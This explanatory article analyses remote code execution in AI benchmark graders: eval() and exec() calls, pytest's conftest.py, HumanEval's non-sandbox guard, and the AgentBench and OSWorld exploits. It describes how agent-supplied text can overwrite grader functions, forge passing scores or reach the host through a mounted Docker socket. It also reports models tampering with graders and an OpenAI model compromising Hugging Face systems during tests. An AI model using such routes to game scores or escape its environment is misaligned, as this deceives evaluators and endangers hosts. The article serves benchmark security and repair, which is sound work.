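# Remote code execution through graders that run agent output

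## How a grader comes to run what an agent wrote

An AI agent is a model that works on a task through tools such as a command shell, a browser or an editor. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. A program called the grader (also called an evaluator, scorer or verifier) turns each finished attempt into a score. The software around the grader, called the harness, sets up each task, runs the agent and then calls the grader. Companies rely partly on these scores to choose which model to deploy, and researchers use them to guide their work.

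Many graders run part of what the agent submits. Often they have to, because the way to find out whether a function sorts a list is to call it. In other cases the programmer wanted only to read an answer, such as a list of numbers, but used a Python function that executes text as a program. In both cases, the agent's instructions run with the grader's permissions, and the agent can use them to set its own score or gain access to the machine that does the grading. Security engineers call this remote code execution, which means that an outsider's code runs inside a system whose designers wanted only the outsider's data.

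### One attempt, from task to score

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. The agent must extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". The harness gives the agent the instructions and an environment containing the language's source code. The agent edits the code, tries it out and stops.

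To grade the work, the harness then applies the agent's changes as a patch in a separate environment and runs the tests there. The tests run the expression in the modified language and compare the result with the expected value, "ace". That value is in the tests, and the agent should not see it. The test runner reports which tests passed, and that report determines the verdict, pass or fail.

This path includes a trust boundary, the line across which data arrives from a party that the receiver should not trust. The patch crosses it, and so does the value that the modified language returns, because the agent's code computed that value. The test report is also suspect, because the agent's code was running where the test runner produced it. All three are agent-controlled data, meaning text, files or program output whose content the agent can determine, directly or through its environment.

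Other benchmarks ask for a short written answer, a finished file or a change to a computer's settings, and their graders read the answer, open the file or inspect the settings. Each of these gives an agent's output another path to the grader. Houlamy and colleagues list the tests, the tools the tests run, the files they read and the reports they produce, and say that agents have already exploited all of them.

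Where a grader's own code runs matters less than one might expect. In all the systems described here, that code is trustworthy but takes its measurements in an environment that the agent controls. Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation framework, runs its scorers on the host computer, outside the sandbox (the restricted environment) in which the agent works. But a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so in that sandbox, among whatever files and processes the agent left behind. Harbor, the framework under both DeepSWE and the benchmark Terminal-Bench, can run the tests in a separate environment or in the agent's own container, an isolated set of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel. Terminal-Bench runs them in the agent's container. DeepSWE uses a separate environment, but any file that the agent's patch adds is present when the tests run. The SWE-bench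 harness uses a fresh container and then reads the verdict from a log that the patch can influence. The Task Standard of the evaluation group METR puts the scoring code in the agent's container under a different user account.

### Four routes from text to running code

The most direct way for a grader to run agent output is dynamic evaluation, which means running a string of text as program code. Python has two built-in functions for this. `eval()` takes a single expression, such as `2+3`, and returns its value. `exec()` takes a whole program, with assignments, loops and definitions, and returns nothing. The Python documentation's *Built-in functions* page warns that both functions execute arbitrary code and that untrusted input will lead to security vulnerabilities.

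eval() is hardly safer than exec(), even though it accepts only an expression. An expression can contain a function call, and the function can do anything the language allows, including running exec() on a longer text. Restricting the built-in functions available to eval() helps little. According to the Python documentation, this "is not a security mechanism", because the executed code can still reach all the others. By default, the text can also use the surrounding program's variables and functions, which in a grader may include the expected answer and the function that does the comparing.

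These warnings are fairly new. In May 2024 the contributor DanielRuf (2024) complained in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* that the documentation of eval() and exec() had none.

A grader can also start another program as a subprocess, and the risk depends largely on how it passes the command. It can pass a list, with the program's name and each argument as separate strings, or it can pass one line of text and ask for the command to be "executed through the shell", as the Python documentation's *subprocess* page puts it. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands, and it gives certain characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for instance, ends one command and begins another. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* illustrates the danger with a function that checks whether a server responds. If the user supplies a server name followed by a semicolon and a second command, the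 shell runs both the check and the second command. If the function uses a list instead, the checking program receives the whole text as a server name, and the second command doesn't run.

Python does not use a shell to run a command unless the programmer asks for one. If the programmer does, the application has to quote every special character itself, according to a security note that aldwinaldwin (2019) quotes in Python's bug tracker. In a grader, the dangerous text could be a file name the agent chose or a command it gave as its answer. Passing the command as a list of arguments, without a shell, prevents a shell from reinterpreting that text. This doesn't help when a grader runs a submitted script, because the agent wrote the program being run.

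The test runner is the least visible route, because the grader's source code need not contain any eval() or any shell command built from the agent's text. Pytest, a common test runner for Python, automatically loads a configuration file named conftest.py and runs the Python code in it, even if no test imports it. An agent that can leave this file in the project folder can therefore get its code executed when the grader runs the tests, even if the tests are unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a working example against SWE-bench in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. The pattern is much older than AI benchmarks. The *Python* chapter of an older guide to secure programming said that privileged programs should never import a module called "user", because importing it executed a start-up file that an untrusted user controlled.

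### Parsing and running

For a program or a patch, the grader has to run something. For an answer that is only data it does not, and the difference shows in a harmless case. Suppose the task asks for a list of numbers and the agent's answer is the text

`[1, 2+3]`

eval() carries out the addition in this text and returns the list [1, 5]. A parser for JSON, a common text format for data, rejects the same text because JSON has lists and numbers but no sums. It raises an exception, as the Python documentation's *json* page specifies for any invalid document. A parser only builds data from a fixed set of forms, while dynamic evaluation does whatever the text describes. The text could equally have contained a call that opens a file.

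On a plain answer such as `[1, 5]` the two give the same result. I would guess this is a large part of why the flaw survives ordinary testing:

 a programmer who tries the grader on well-formed answers sees nothing wrong.

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses nearly the same situation as an example in its *CWE-95* entry. A short script prompts the user for numbers separated by commas, reads them with eval() and adds them up. A user who types a suitable expression instead can make the script delete every file in the current folder. The repaired version splits the text at the commas and converts each piece to an integer, so anything that is not a number produces an error.

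Models often write lists in Python's notation, with single quotation marks that JSON does not accept, so a strict JSON parser will also reject some honest answers. Python's ast.literal_eval() function reads plain values written in this notation. According to a participant in Python's issue tracker, its key promise is that it will not permit arbitrary code execution. Wang and colleagues include it in their checklist for benchmark designers, alongside JSON parsers and schema validators (programs that check data against a declared format). But MITRE lists it as a discouraged practice because deeply nested input can exhaust the computer's memory. JSON parsers have the same problem to some degree, and the Python documentation recommends limiting the size of untrusted input.

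For a grader, the checklist's advice is better, with a size limit added, because a crash does far less harm than running the agent's code. A crash can still cause problems, though. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, Wang and colleagues found that an error inside the grader produced a missing score, which later steps did not count as a failure.

### What the code inherits

A process's privileges determine which files it can read and write, which programs it can start, and which machines it can connect to. Before grading, the agent can do only what its own environment permits. When the grader runs the agent's code, that code can also do whatever the grader's process is permitted to do. The severity depends on what the grader's process can do that the agent couldn't already do.

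What the agent's code can reach also depends on how the grader runs it. Code run through eval() or exec() shares the grader's process and memory, so it can replace the grader's functions while the grader is running. If the same process grades many attempts, the replacement stays in place for later ones. A program started by a subprocess call has its own process and cannot directly access the grader's variables, but it normally runs under the same user account, with access to the same files and network, unless the harness restricts it.

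A grader might run on a university server under an ordinary user account. It can read the file of correct answers and write the file of scores. It also holds a network service key for a commercial model that marks some of the answers. The agent works in a container without the correct answers, the score file or network access. It submits text that should be a list, and the grader passes that text to eval().

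With access to the answer file, the agent's code can look up the correct value and return it. The comparison still works as intended, but the agent passes without solving the task. With access to the score file, the code can, without needing the answers, record a pass for this task or for tasks the agent has not yet attempted, or lower a competing model's results. The key is unrelated to the benchmark, but anyone who copies it can use the service at the university's expense until someone revokes the key. The code can send both the key and the answers out over the grader's network connection.

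The code runs under an ordinary account, so it cannot read other users' private files or change the server's configuration unless it finds a second weakness. The operator can also limit the damage by moving the key to a different process. The other two permissions are harder to remove, because some process has to read the correct answer and record the score, but it is enough to withhold them from the process that runs the agent's code.

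The example contains two harms: a false score, which misleads everyone who relies on it, and a compromised host, which endangers the machine and whatever it can reach. Either can occur alone. A container around the whole grading step may protect the server while the agent's code, running inside the container, rewrites the result. The code could also steal the key and leave the score accurate.

If a grader has excessive permissions, code that can falsify a score could also take over the host machine. Wang and colleagues give the example of AgentBench, where a grading container ran with full administrator rights and had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that manages the host's containers. Agents have also reached outside systems during evaluations by a different route. Houlamy and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests compromised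 systems at the AI company Hugging Face after exploiting weaknesses in a package server that they had permission to use.

### The flaw and its neighbours

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sort the defects of agent benchmarks into eight classes, V1 to V8, which guide their automated auditing tool, BenchJack. Class V3 is remote code execution in the grader, and the paper's definition covers any grader that "parses or executes" data under the agent's control. Taken literally, "parses" is too broad, because it would cover the JSON parsers that the same paper prescribes as a fix. The definition makes sense if "parses" means parsing the data as code.

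Three other classes lie close to V3. The examples in the table are the paper's own.

| Class | Defect | Example in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| V1, isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment or a process | SWE-bench: a file that the agent adds is still there when the tests run |
| V3, remote code execution | The grader executes agent-controlled data | AgentBench: the grader passes a text answer to eval() |
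| V4, prompt injection of a judge | A model acting as judge reads the agent's text as instructions | WebArena: the agent's answer enters the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off |
| V7, trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a signal that the agent could have produced | FrontierSWE: the agent can write the file that holds the reward |

A shared environment is neither necessary nor sufficient for V3. An agent can send its code to a remote test server that it has no other access to, and the code can still run there with the server's privileges. An agent that shares a folder with the grader may only edit a file of expected results, which the grader reads as plain data.

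The paper describes class V7 as a generalisation of V3 from executed code to any signal that the agent can influence. In the FrontierSWE case, the grader could parse the reward file correctly and still get a forged number. Replacing eval() with a parser therefore fixes V3 but not V7.

Prompt injection resembles V3 because in both cases data is treated as instructions. In prompt injection, though, the interpreter is a language model, which may or may not follow a sentence from the agent such as "this answer must be judged correct". No program code runs, and if the judge has no tools, the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict.

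The categories overlap. Wang and colleagues illustrate V1 with the SWE-bench configuration file, but their table of audited benchmarks gives V7 as the main flaw of SWE-bench Verified. The mechanism there is that the test runner executes the agent's code, which sounds much like V3. Houlamy and colleagues group attacks by the property they violate instead of by their cause, and they put the same trick under "forged observations". For someone repairing a grader, the label matters less than which process runs the agent's code and what that process can change.

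### Eval injection, and the word "remote"

Outside AI, the nearest established name for the flaw is eval injection, number 95 in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A product has this weakness when it passes outside input to a dynamic evaluation call without neutralising the code syntax in it. The entry dates from 2006 and falls under a broader one for code injection, CWE-94. According to the entry, attackers can use the flaw to read restricted data, gain privileges and run unauthorised commands, and the actions of injected code often go unlogged. The missing logs are a problem for benchmark operators, who may have nothing else to check when a score looks too good. GCVE's *CWE-95* page, in a public vulnerability database, links 380 published vulnerabilities to the weakness, and MITRE now marks it as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning software.

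CWE-95 covers only part of V3. A command that reaches a shell has its own entry, OS command injection, which OpenSSF's *CWE-78* page explains. When a grader runs a submitted program on purpose, "injection" is the wrong word, because the code is the submission and there is no code syntax to neutralise. MITRE's first recommendation is to rewrite the software so that it does not need eval(). This solves the problem when the submission is a list of numbers, but not when the grader has to run programs. Such a grader has to limit what the running code can reach.

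"Remote" is also a loose term here. In security writing, it usually means that an attacker gets code to run on another machine over a network. A submission to a distant test server fits that description, but in many harnesses the agent's environment and the grader are on the same computer, sometimes in the same container, so the code crosses only a trust boundary.

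## HumanEval, a harness built to run model-written programs

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, together with a program that grades the answers. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and the grader has to run that code to check it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built the benchmark to test Codex, a language model further trained on public code from GitHub. Codex had no tools, so it was not an agent. But the developers of later harnesses, including some for agents, copied HumanEval's grading code, which is a single 230-line file.

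### Why HumanEval runs the answers

Most earlier benchmarks for code compared the model's text with a reference solution, either exactly or with BLEU, a machine-translation score for overlapping phrases. Comparing text misses many correct answers, because two programs can do the same thing with hardly a line in common. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs, the scores of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. HumanEval instead uses unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, which call the function with known inputs and check what it returns.

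The paper's measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes when someone draws them at random from the n programs that the model wrote for a problem. If c of the n programs passed, pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with a hundred. At high k, a single false pass is expensive: if 199 programs fail and one gets a pass that it did not earn, the problem's pass@100 rises from 0 to 0.5.

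Generating 200 programs for each of HumanEval's 164 problems produces 32,800 programs, more than anyone is going to read before they run. The sample output in OpenAI's README for the harness shows the whole batch taking about 16 minutes.

### From the model's text to "passed"

Shinn, in *Reflexion*, a repository for research on agents that learn from written feedback, included a full copy of the original harness. It comes with a toy problem, a function called return1 that should return the number 1. For a correct answer, the execution file assembles this program:

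```
def return1():
    return 1
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate() == 1
check(return1)
```

The first line is the prompt and the second is the model's completion. The next two lines are the problem's tests, and the harness adds the last line to start them.

The harness then starts a separate Python process for this program and shares an empty list with it. The process creates a temporary folder, moves into it and calls a function named reliability_guard, which disables some of Python's more destructive functions. The process also discards anything the program prints, blocks keyboard input and starts a timer, which defaults to three seconds. Then it passes the program text to exec(), with an empty dictionary to hold the program's global variables.

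If exec() finishes without an exception, the process adds the word "passed" to the shared list. If the timer runs out first, it adds "timed out". For any other exception, including one raised by a failed test, it adds "failed" and the error message. The parent process waits one second longer than the time limit, kills the other process if it is still running, and reads the first entry in the list.

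The second clock is needed because the timer works by raising an exception inside the model's program, and a program that catches every exception may catch that one too. The parent's kill command works regardless of which exceptions the program catches. The parent also treats an empty list as "timed out", so a program that crashes its process fails. This is safer than how MLE-bench handles missing scores.

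OpenAI supplied six sample answers to the toy problem, and three of them misbehave. One tries to run a system command that deletes a folder, and fails because the guard has disabled the function that starts programs. OpenAI evidently had destructive programs in mind, though crude ones. Another sample sleeps for ten seconds and times out, and a third waits for someone to type a number and gets an error. The remaining three return 1, so the expected pass@1 is 0.5.

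The harness is much weaker against a program written to obtain a pass. "Passed" means only that exec() returned without an exception. The model's code, the tests and the line that records the verdict all run in the same process, and the model's code runs before the tests. The empty dictionary passed to exec() hides the harness's own variables from ordinary lookup, but the program can still import modules and use them to reach other parts of the process. The parent process receives only the verdict, with no independent evidence that any test ran.

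### What reliability_guard switches off

The guard replaces functions with None, Python's value for "nothing", so that calling them raises an error. It disables 26 functions in Python's os module this way, including those that delete or rename files, change permissions, and create or kill processes. It also disables the usual functions for deleting or moving whole folders, the class that starts other programs, and the commands that quit Python. It blocks the import of five modules, including one that can inspect and stop other processes.

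According to the comment at the top, the function is meant to keep generated code from interfering with the test, for instance by killing other processes or removing files. The comment also warns that the function "is NOT a security sandbox".

The warning is right, because the guard changes only what certain names refer to in one process's memory. The operating system still grants that process every permission of the user who started it. The harness itself relies on this when it saves three of the functions under other names before calling the guard, so it can still use them to clean up the temporary folder. The list is also incomplete by design. The guard leaves Python's file-opening function in place because ordinary programs need it, and it does nothing about network connections.

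The guard can also set a memory limit, but the harness calls it without one. OpenAI notes in the README that correct programs may fail when the computer runs out of memory. The harness runs four programs at a time by default, so one that uses too much memory could presumably make correct programs running alongside it fail.

The guard is still useful because it stops a faulty program from deleting the user's files by the most common routes. "Reliability" is a fair name for that, but problems arise when someone mistakes it for security.

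### The warning and the disabled line

In the HumanEval README, OpenAI describes the harness as existing "to run untrusted model-generated code" and strongly encourages users not to do so outside a robust security sandbox. OpenAI also shipped the harness with the exec() line commented out, so that users would have to find the line, read the disclaimer above it and restore the call themselves. In the layout that later copies preserve, the call is the only statement in its block. Commenting it out leaves the block empty, which Python rejects, so the harness would not start until someone restored the call.

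OpenAI's README still described the call as commented out in April 2024. A related OpenAI harness, *human eval infilling*, in which the model fills a gap in existing code, had the same warning and the same disabled call in May 2024. Klu's *humaneval benchmark*, a software vendor's glossary entry, dates the main repository's last update to January 2025. The call is probably still commented out today, but changes since April 2024 could have affected it.

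The disabled line is a rather clever safeguard and easy to add, but it can only make users pause, not check whether they have a sandbox. Once a user enables the line, it stays enabled, and anyone who copies the edited file gets a harness that runs model-written code immediately.

### What later copies kept

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, turned the file into a general metric called code_eval, which accepts any Python programs and any tests. A comment in *code_eval / execute.py* credits OpenAI's release. In this version, the exec() call is active and the long warning beside it is gone. The guard remains, with its note that it is not a sandbox.

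Hugging Face moved the warning to the metric's main file and replaced the disabled line with a switch. The user must set an environment variable called HF_ALLOW_CODE_EVAL before the metric will run. This is more convenient than editing source code, and nobody can pass the setting on by accident with a copied file. But the setting, like the edit, records only that the user agreed. It can also authorise more than the user intended. The tool changed in *Update python_interpreter_tool.py* runs Python code for a model and checks the same variable, so someone who sets it to grade programs also switches on the tool if both run in the same environment.

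The evaluation code for DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps the warning almost word for word, but the call directly beneath it is active, so the disclaimer no longer stops the program. The comment still includes the instruction to uncomment that line.

DeepSeek's version also grades programs in other languages, including Go, JavaScript, C++, PHP and shell scripts, but it doesn't use the guard for them. The harness has to start a compiler or an interpreter for these languages, and the guard would disable the Python function that starts it. The guard also wouldn't restrain a compiled C++ program, which doesn't use Python's functions. Most of the nine branches for other languages still have a time limit, and four have the copied warning.

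Other descendants kept more of the original HumanEval harness. *effibench-leaderboard / execution.py*, from a benchmark that measures how efficient generated code is, calls the guard and then runs exec(). The guard is also found in agent evaluation. All Hands AI's *evaluation.mint.utils*, part of the documentation for the coding agent OpenHands, lists it among the helper functions for MINT, a benchmark of multi-turn tasks. *py executor*, a script that also grades HumanEval answers, isolates the model's program less. It gives exec() the script's own global variables instead of an empty dictionary, so the program can read and overwrite the grading functions.

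These copies kept the time limit, the assembled program, and the exec() call, which grading requires. They kept the advice to use a sandbox only as text, if at all, because none of the code depended on it.

### Versions that supply a container

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains a version of HumanEval for the Inspect AI framework. As of 2026, the sandbox setting in UK AISI's *HumanEval* defaults to Docker, so programs run in a container unless the user chooses something else. Most people leave defaults alone, so this protects careless users, whereas OpenAI's harness doesn't protect those who have restored the line.

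Inspect also reports failures more precisely than OpenAI's harness, which records "timed out" both for a slow program and for a process that died without reporting a result. UK AISI's *extensions sandboxes* documentation explains how a scorer can distinguish a program that exceeded its time limit from a Docker service that stopped responding. The scorer can then mark the slow program as wrong without counting sandbox failures against the model.

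EvalScope, an evaluation framework from Alibaba's model-sharing platform ModelScope, also supports containers, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether HumanEval needs one. As of June 2026, EvalScope's *HumanEval* entry says the benchmark "requires" a sandbox, and its example commands switch one on. A security warning in the same entry says that code runs in the local environment by default. The settings in EvalScope's *Sandbox Environment Usage* support the warning, since the option that enables the sandbox is set to false. A user who leaves that option out of the command therefore probably runs the model's code on their own machine.

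Even UK AISI's version deals mainly with the danger to the host. It still combines the model's function with the unit tests, runs them in one subprocess, and marks the answer correct if all the tests pass. A container around that subprocess protects the user's files from a destructive program but doesn't isolate the tests from the model's code.

### How unlikely is hostile code?

In the comment above the disabled line, OpenAI calls it "highly unlikely" that a model's answers to the test problems would be overtly malicious. It considers damage more likely to come from a model's lack of capability or alignment.

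This was reasonable for Codex, which had been trained to predict the next piece of text in files from GitHub and was not rewarded for passing tests. The researchers also stopped its output as soon as it began a new function or class, which left little room for anything beyond the requested function. Codex could still write harmful code by mistake or by imitating malicious programs, some of which GitHub is known to host. Because of these risks, Chen and colleagues ran Codex's programs in their own sandbox with restricted network access.

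Developers have since trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding programs that pass the tests. If the grader is open to tampering, a program that tampers with it gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training can reinforce either behavior. Models may therefore write harmful programs because of what training rewarded, not only by chance or by imitating bad code. METR and others have caught models tampering with graders without being asked to.

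More overtly malicious behaviour has also occurred, during a test of cyberattack skills. *GPT-5.6 Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (Kelly, 2026), a post on the vendor Waxell's blog, reports that the attacker in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face obtained internal datasets and service credentials, and that OpenAI confirmed its model's role five days after Hugging Face detected the break-in. Because of the setting, the case is weak evidence about what a model does when asked for a sorting function, but it is strong evidence that hosts can no longer rely on models being unable to attack them.

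In the comment, OpenAI warns users to protect their "host or network". This warning doesn't cover false scores well, because a program may record an undeserved pass without affecting either, and the program need not be malicious in any ordinary sense.

The stakes are now low for HumanEval itself. Klu describes the benchmark as saturated as of October 2026 and says developers of leading models report it only for base models, if at all. Base models have had the initial training on text but usually not the later training for reward, so they still come closest to fitting the 2021 assumption. The problems are also easy enough that a strong model gains little by cheating. Neither reason applies to the copied code, because Hugging Face's metric will run whatever tests a user supplies on answers from any model, including answers to tasks too hard for the model to solve honestly.

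## AgentBench and OSWorld, where answers meant as data were run as code

HumanEval's grader has to run the model's answer, because the answer is a program. The graders in two later benchmarks, AgentBench and OSWorld, only needed to read a list, but they passed its text to eval(). The list contained database query results in AgentBench and the apps pinned to a desktop in OSWorld.

### The database task in AgentBench

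*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that tests language models as agents in eight environments, including an operating system, a database and a digital card game. In October 2025 the maintainers, a group at Tsinghua University, released a version in which the agent acts through function calls, structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments. The README in THUDM's *AgentBench* code repository lists five task types for this version: a database, an operating system, a knowledge graph, a web shop and a text-based household game.

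In the database task, dbbench, the agent queries a MySQL database to answer a question and submits the result through a tool named commit_final_answer. The tool's declaration defines the answer as an array of strings, such as `["Ann", "Bo"]`. The grader compares the submitted answer with the correct query result, without using a model as a judge.

A model can send an argument of a type other than the declared one unless the harness checks, and Wang and colleagues found that dbbench did not check. Its result processor, which prepares answers for comparison, took the value of the first argument whatever its type. If that value was a string that began with "[" and ended with "]", the processor passed it to eval().

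The branch was probably added to accept correct answers sent as strings. A model may send its list as `"['Ann', 'Bo']"`, and a grader that compared this string with a list would mark it wrong. eval() converts the string to a list in one line. But a string that starts and ends with brackets can also contain a function call, which eval() would run.

Either of two ordinary precautions would have prevented this. A type check on the tool call would have kept strings from reaching the branch, and using a parser instead of eval() would have made them harmless even if they did.

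### Why one answer changed later verdicts

AgentBench's controller distributes samples to task workers, programs that stay running and handle one sample after another, so each answer does not get a fresh grading process. THUDM warns in the README that the worker for the household game leaks memory until someone restarts it, which would be a problem only in a long-running process.

Code that reaches eval() in such a worker can therefore replace the grader's functions for every later sample. This works because Python looks up a function by name at each call. The source files on disk don't change, so someone who reads them afterwards won't see the replacement.

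Wang and colleagues built an exploit that replaced two of the grader's functions. The first converts special values to a common form before the comparison. Its replacement returned the same value for every input, so the agent's answer and the correct answer became identical and the current sample passed. The second compares the two answers. Its replacement always reported a match, so every later sample passed regardless of the agent's answer.

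The README's standard setup has a single database worker, so one answer is enough to spoil the rest of a run. With five workers, a replacement in one does not affect the other four, but an agent that sends the same answer to every question will make the replacement in each worker on the first sample that worker handles. The replacement lasts until the worker is restarted, so a second model evaluated before then will also pass every database question, and the cause will not appear in its transcript.

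In the test, all 300 of the benchmark's database samples passed, out of 903 samples in total. The exploit used a script in place of a model, and Wang and colleagues say they have not shown frontier models using such exploits in ordinary evaluations. The result is therefore evidence of what the grader would accept, and it gives no particular reason to doubt the published AgentBench scores.

The other four task types scored zero. Each has its own worker, and their answers do not pass through the database task's result processor, so the replaced functions did not affect them. This separation holds only while the agent's code stays inside the database worker's process, and the worker had enough permissions for the code to leave it.

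### Root rights and the Docker socket

Docker starts containers through a background program, the daemon, which normally runs on the host with full administrator rights. Other programs send the daemon requests by writing to a special file called a socket. AgentBench's configuration made the host's socket available inside the database worker's container and ran the worker as root, the administrator account.

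The daemon is not bound by a container's limits. Any process that can write to the socket can tell the daemon to start a second container with the host's entire disk attached, and can then read or change the disk through that container. The socket's file permissions usually allow access only to root and the members of one group, but the worker ran as root and so had access.

An expression in a database answer could therefore lead to control of the whole machine. Control of the daemon would also have given access to the containers of the other task types. Wang and colleagues used their exploit only to change scores, which produced the 300 passes, but they describe nothing that would have prevented them from going further.

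Wang and colleagues write that the task needs neither permission, because dbbench only compares strings and never has to start a container, but they may be wrong about the container. THUDM's README lists a MySQL image among the downloads for dbbench, and a Redis server "for container allocation", which suggests that something in the system starts database containers on demand. If the worker does this itself, removing the Docker socket would break the benchmark. A small separate service could hold the socket and accept a single request, to start a fresh database, while the process that reads the agent's answers has no access to Docker.

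In their checklist for benchmark designers, Wang and colleagues advise against mounting the Docker socket in "the agent's environment". AgentBench shows that this wording is too narrow, because the database worker was part of the grader's environment, but eval() ran the agent's code there.

### A desktop setting read from a virtual machine

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lists 369 tasks and 134 evaluation functions. The agent works in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software with its own operating-system kernel. The grader runs outside the virtual machine. When the agent stops, functions called getters fetch files, settings and program output from the virtual machine, and functions called metrics compare them with what the task requires.

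This arrangement appears much safer than HumanEval's, in which the model's program and the tests share a process. To attack the grader directly, the agent would have to escape the virtual machine, which usually requires a flaw in the virtualisation software.

One metric made that unnecessary. It deals with the favourite apps of GNOME, a common Linux desktop, which appear as icons in a bar on the screen. A command in the virtual machine prints this setting as text, such as

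`['firefox.desktop', 'thunderbird.desktop']`

The command's output looks like a Python list, and the metric converted it to one by calling eval() on the host. But the agent controls the virtual machine, so it also controls what the command prints. Wang and colleagues report that during one particular task, an agent can put an expression in this output, and that the grader then runs it outside the virtual machine.

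The virtual machine contained the agent's processes throughout, but the grader fetched the text and ran it. Isolation controls which processes can reach which resources, not what a trusted process does with the data it collects. This case is easier to overlook than AgentBench's because the agent never submits the text as an answer. A reviewer who checked only where the grader handles answers would miss a desktop setting.

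How bad this is depends on which machine is the host. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the benchmark at first ran its virtual machines on users' own computers, and the maintainers have since added support for running up to 50 environments at once on Amazon's cloud. A program that starts cloud machines needs credentials to do so, and code that runs inside that program may be able to use them. For the verified leaderboard, the maintainers run other people's agents themselves, so the exposed host would be theirs.

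Inspect Evals' *OSWorld*, a version of the benchmark for the Inspect AI framework, supports 246 of the 369 tasks and runs almost all of OSWorld's code, including the metrics, inside the agent's sandbox. The developer chose this to reuse the original code unmodified, but it also helps protect the host, because an expression that a metric evaluates would run in the sandbox instead. The score is no safer, since the scoring code now runs in the same sandbox where the agent has been working.

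### What the 369 passes consist of

Wang and colleagues report passing all 369 OSWorld tasks without legitimately solving any of them. The exploit combined three flaws, so eval() does not account for all of the passes.

The eval() call occurs in the grading of a single task, but once the agent's code runs on the host, it can overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks. If that task comes up early, the agent could in principle use this one flaw to control its scores on nearly the whole benchmark.

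Thirty passes need no code execution at all. OSWorld contains some tasks that cannot be done, to test whether the agent notices, and the correct response is to end with an action named FAIL. The metric looks only at that last action, so an agent that gives up at once gets full marks on these tasks. (XLANG Lab found in 2025 that some tasks marked as infeasible were in fact possible, for instance with an extension that nobody had thought of, so the label itself is not entirely reliable.)

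For about 300 other tasks, the grader checks files or settings in the virtual machine, and the agent can create just enough of them to pass without doing the work. This is sometimes hard to distinguish from an honest solution. An agent that writes a correct file from the command line, without opening the office program, has arguably done what the user wanted. An agent has cheated if its file passes the check but would be useless to the user.

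If the two groups do not overlap, the FAIL action and the staged files together account for roughly 330 tasks, or about nine in ten, and only the remaining 40 or so depend on the eval() call. This fits the paper's main table, which lists trust in untrusted output (V7) as OSWorld's major flaw, although the detailed account of the exploit puts code execution first. The eval() call therefore contributed less to the score than the reported total suggests, but it was the flaw that put the host at risk.

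An earlier audit by the same group got a lower score. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported in April that the team's exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld, the lowest result among the eight benchmarks. Buntz doesn't break the score down by flaw, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. 73% of the 369 tasks is about 269, somewhat fewer than the later paper attributes to staged files and settings. An exploit that controlled the host could have overwritten the other scores as well. Most likely, the April exploit faked the state of the virtual machine task by task, and the group added the route through eval() later.

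### Reading a list without running it

For both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues replaced eval() with ast.literal_eval(), which parses only plain Python values. In OSWorld, they added a length limit, a type check on the result and a pattern that its text must match. In AgentBench, they also made the code that receives the tool call reject anything other than a string or a list and cap the answer at 4,096 characters.

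Such a repair is harder to get right for honest answers than for malicious ones, because honest answers come in more notations than a programmer expects. The table compares how eval() and the two usual parsers, json.loads() for JSON and ast.literal_eval() for Python's notation, handle some harmless answers a database agent might send.

| Text of the answer | eval() | json.loads() | ast.literal_eval() |
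|---|---|---|---|
| `["Ann", "Bo"]` | list | list | list |
| `['Ann', 'Bo']` | list | error | list |
| `[('Ann', 3)]` | list | error | list |
| `[null]` | error | list | error |
| `[Decimal('12.50')]` | list, if the grader has imported Decimal | error | error |
| `[Untitled]` | error | error | error |

Python's notation is more forgiving than JSON here, and OSWorld nearly requires it because the desktop command prints single quotation marks. JSON handles missing values better, writing them as null. In the AgentBench repair that Wang and colleagues describe, the harness converts a list to JSON, and the result processor then reads that text with the Python parser. This works for lists of ordinary strings, which are all the declared type permits, but the parser could not read a null in the list.

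The Decimal row shows the one real convenience of eval(). Python's database software often returns exact decimal numbers in this form, and an agent may copy one straight into its answer. A parser rejects it because it is a function call. An honest agent can lose credit for a sample this way, but it can avoid this by sending "12.50" as a string, as the tool's declaration specifies.

An AgentBench answer such as `[Untitled]` may be correct even if the parser rejects it, since the brackets could be part of a photograph's title in the database. The AgentBench repair therefore compares any text that is not a valid literal as ordinary text. A hostile expression is compared the same way and does not match. OSWorld needs the opposite rule, where text that does not parse as a list fails, because a setting that should contain a list and doesn't is wrong. Even so, a valid list can fail to parse. GNOME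 prints an empty list as `@as []`, with a type label in front, which both eval() and the Python parser reject.

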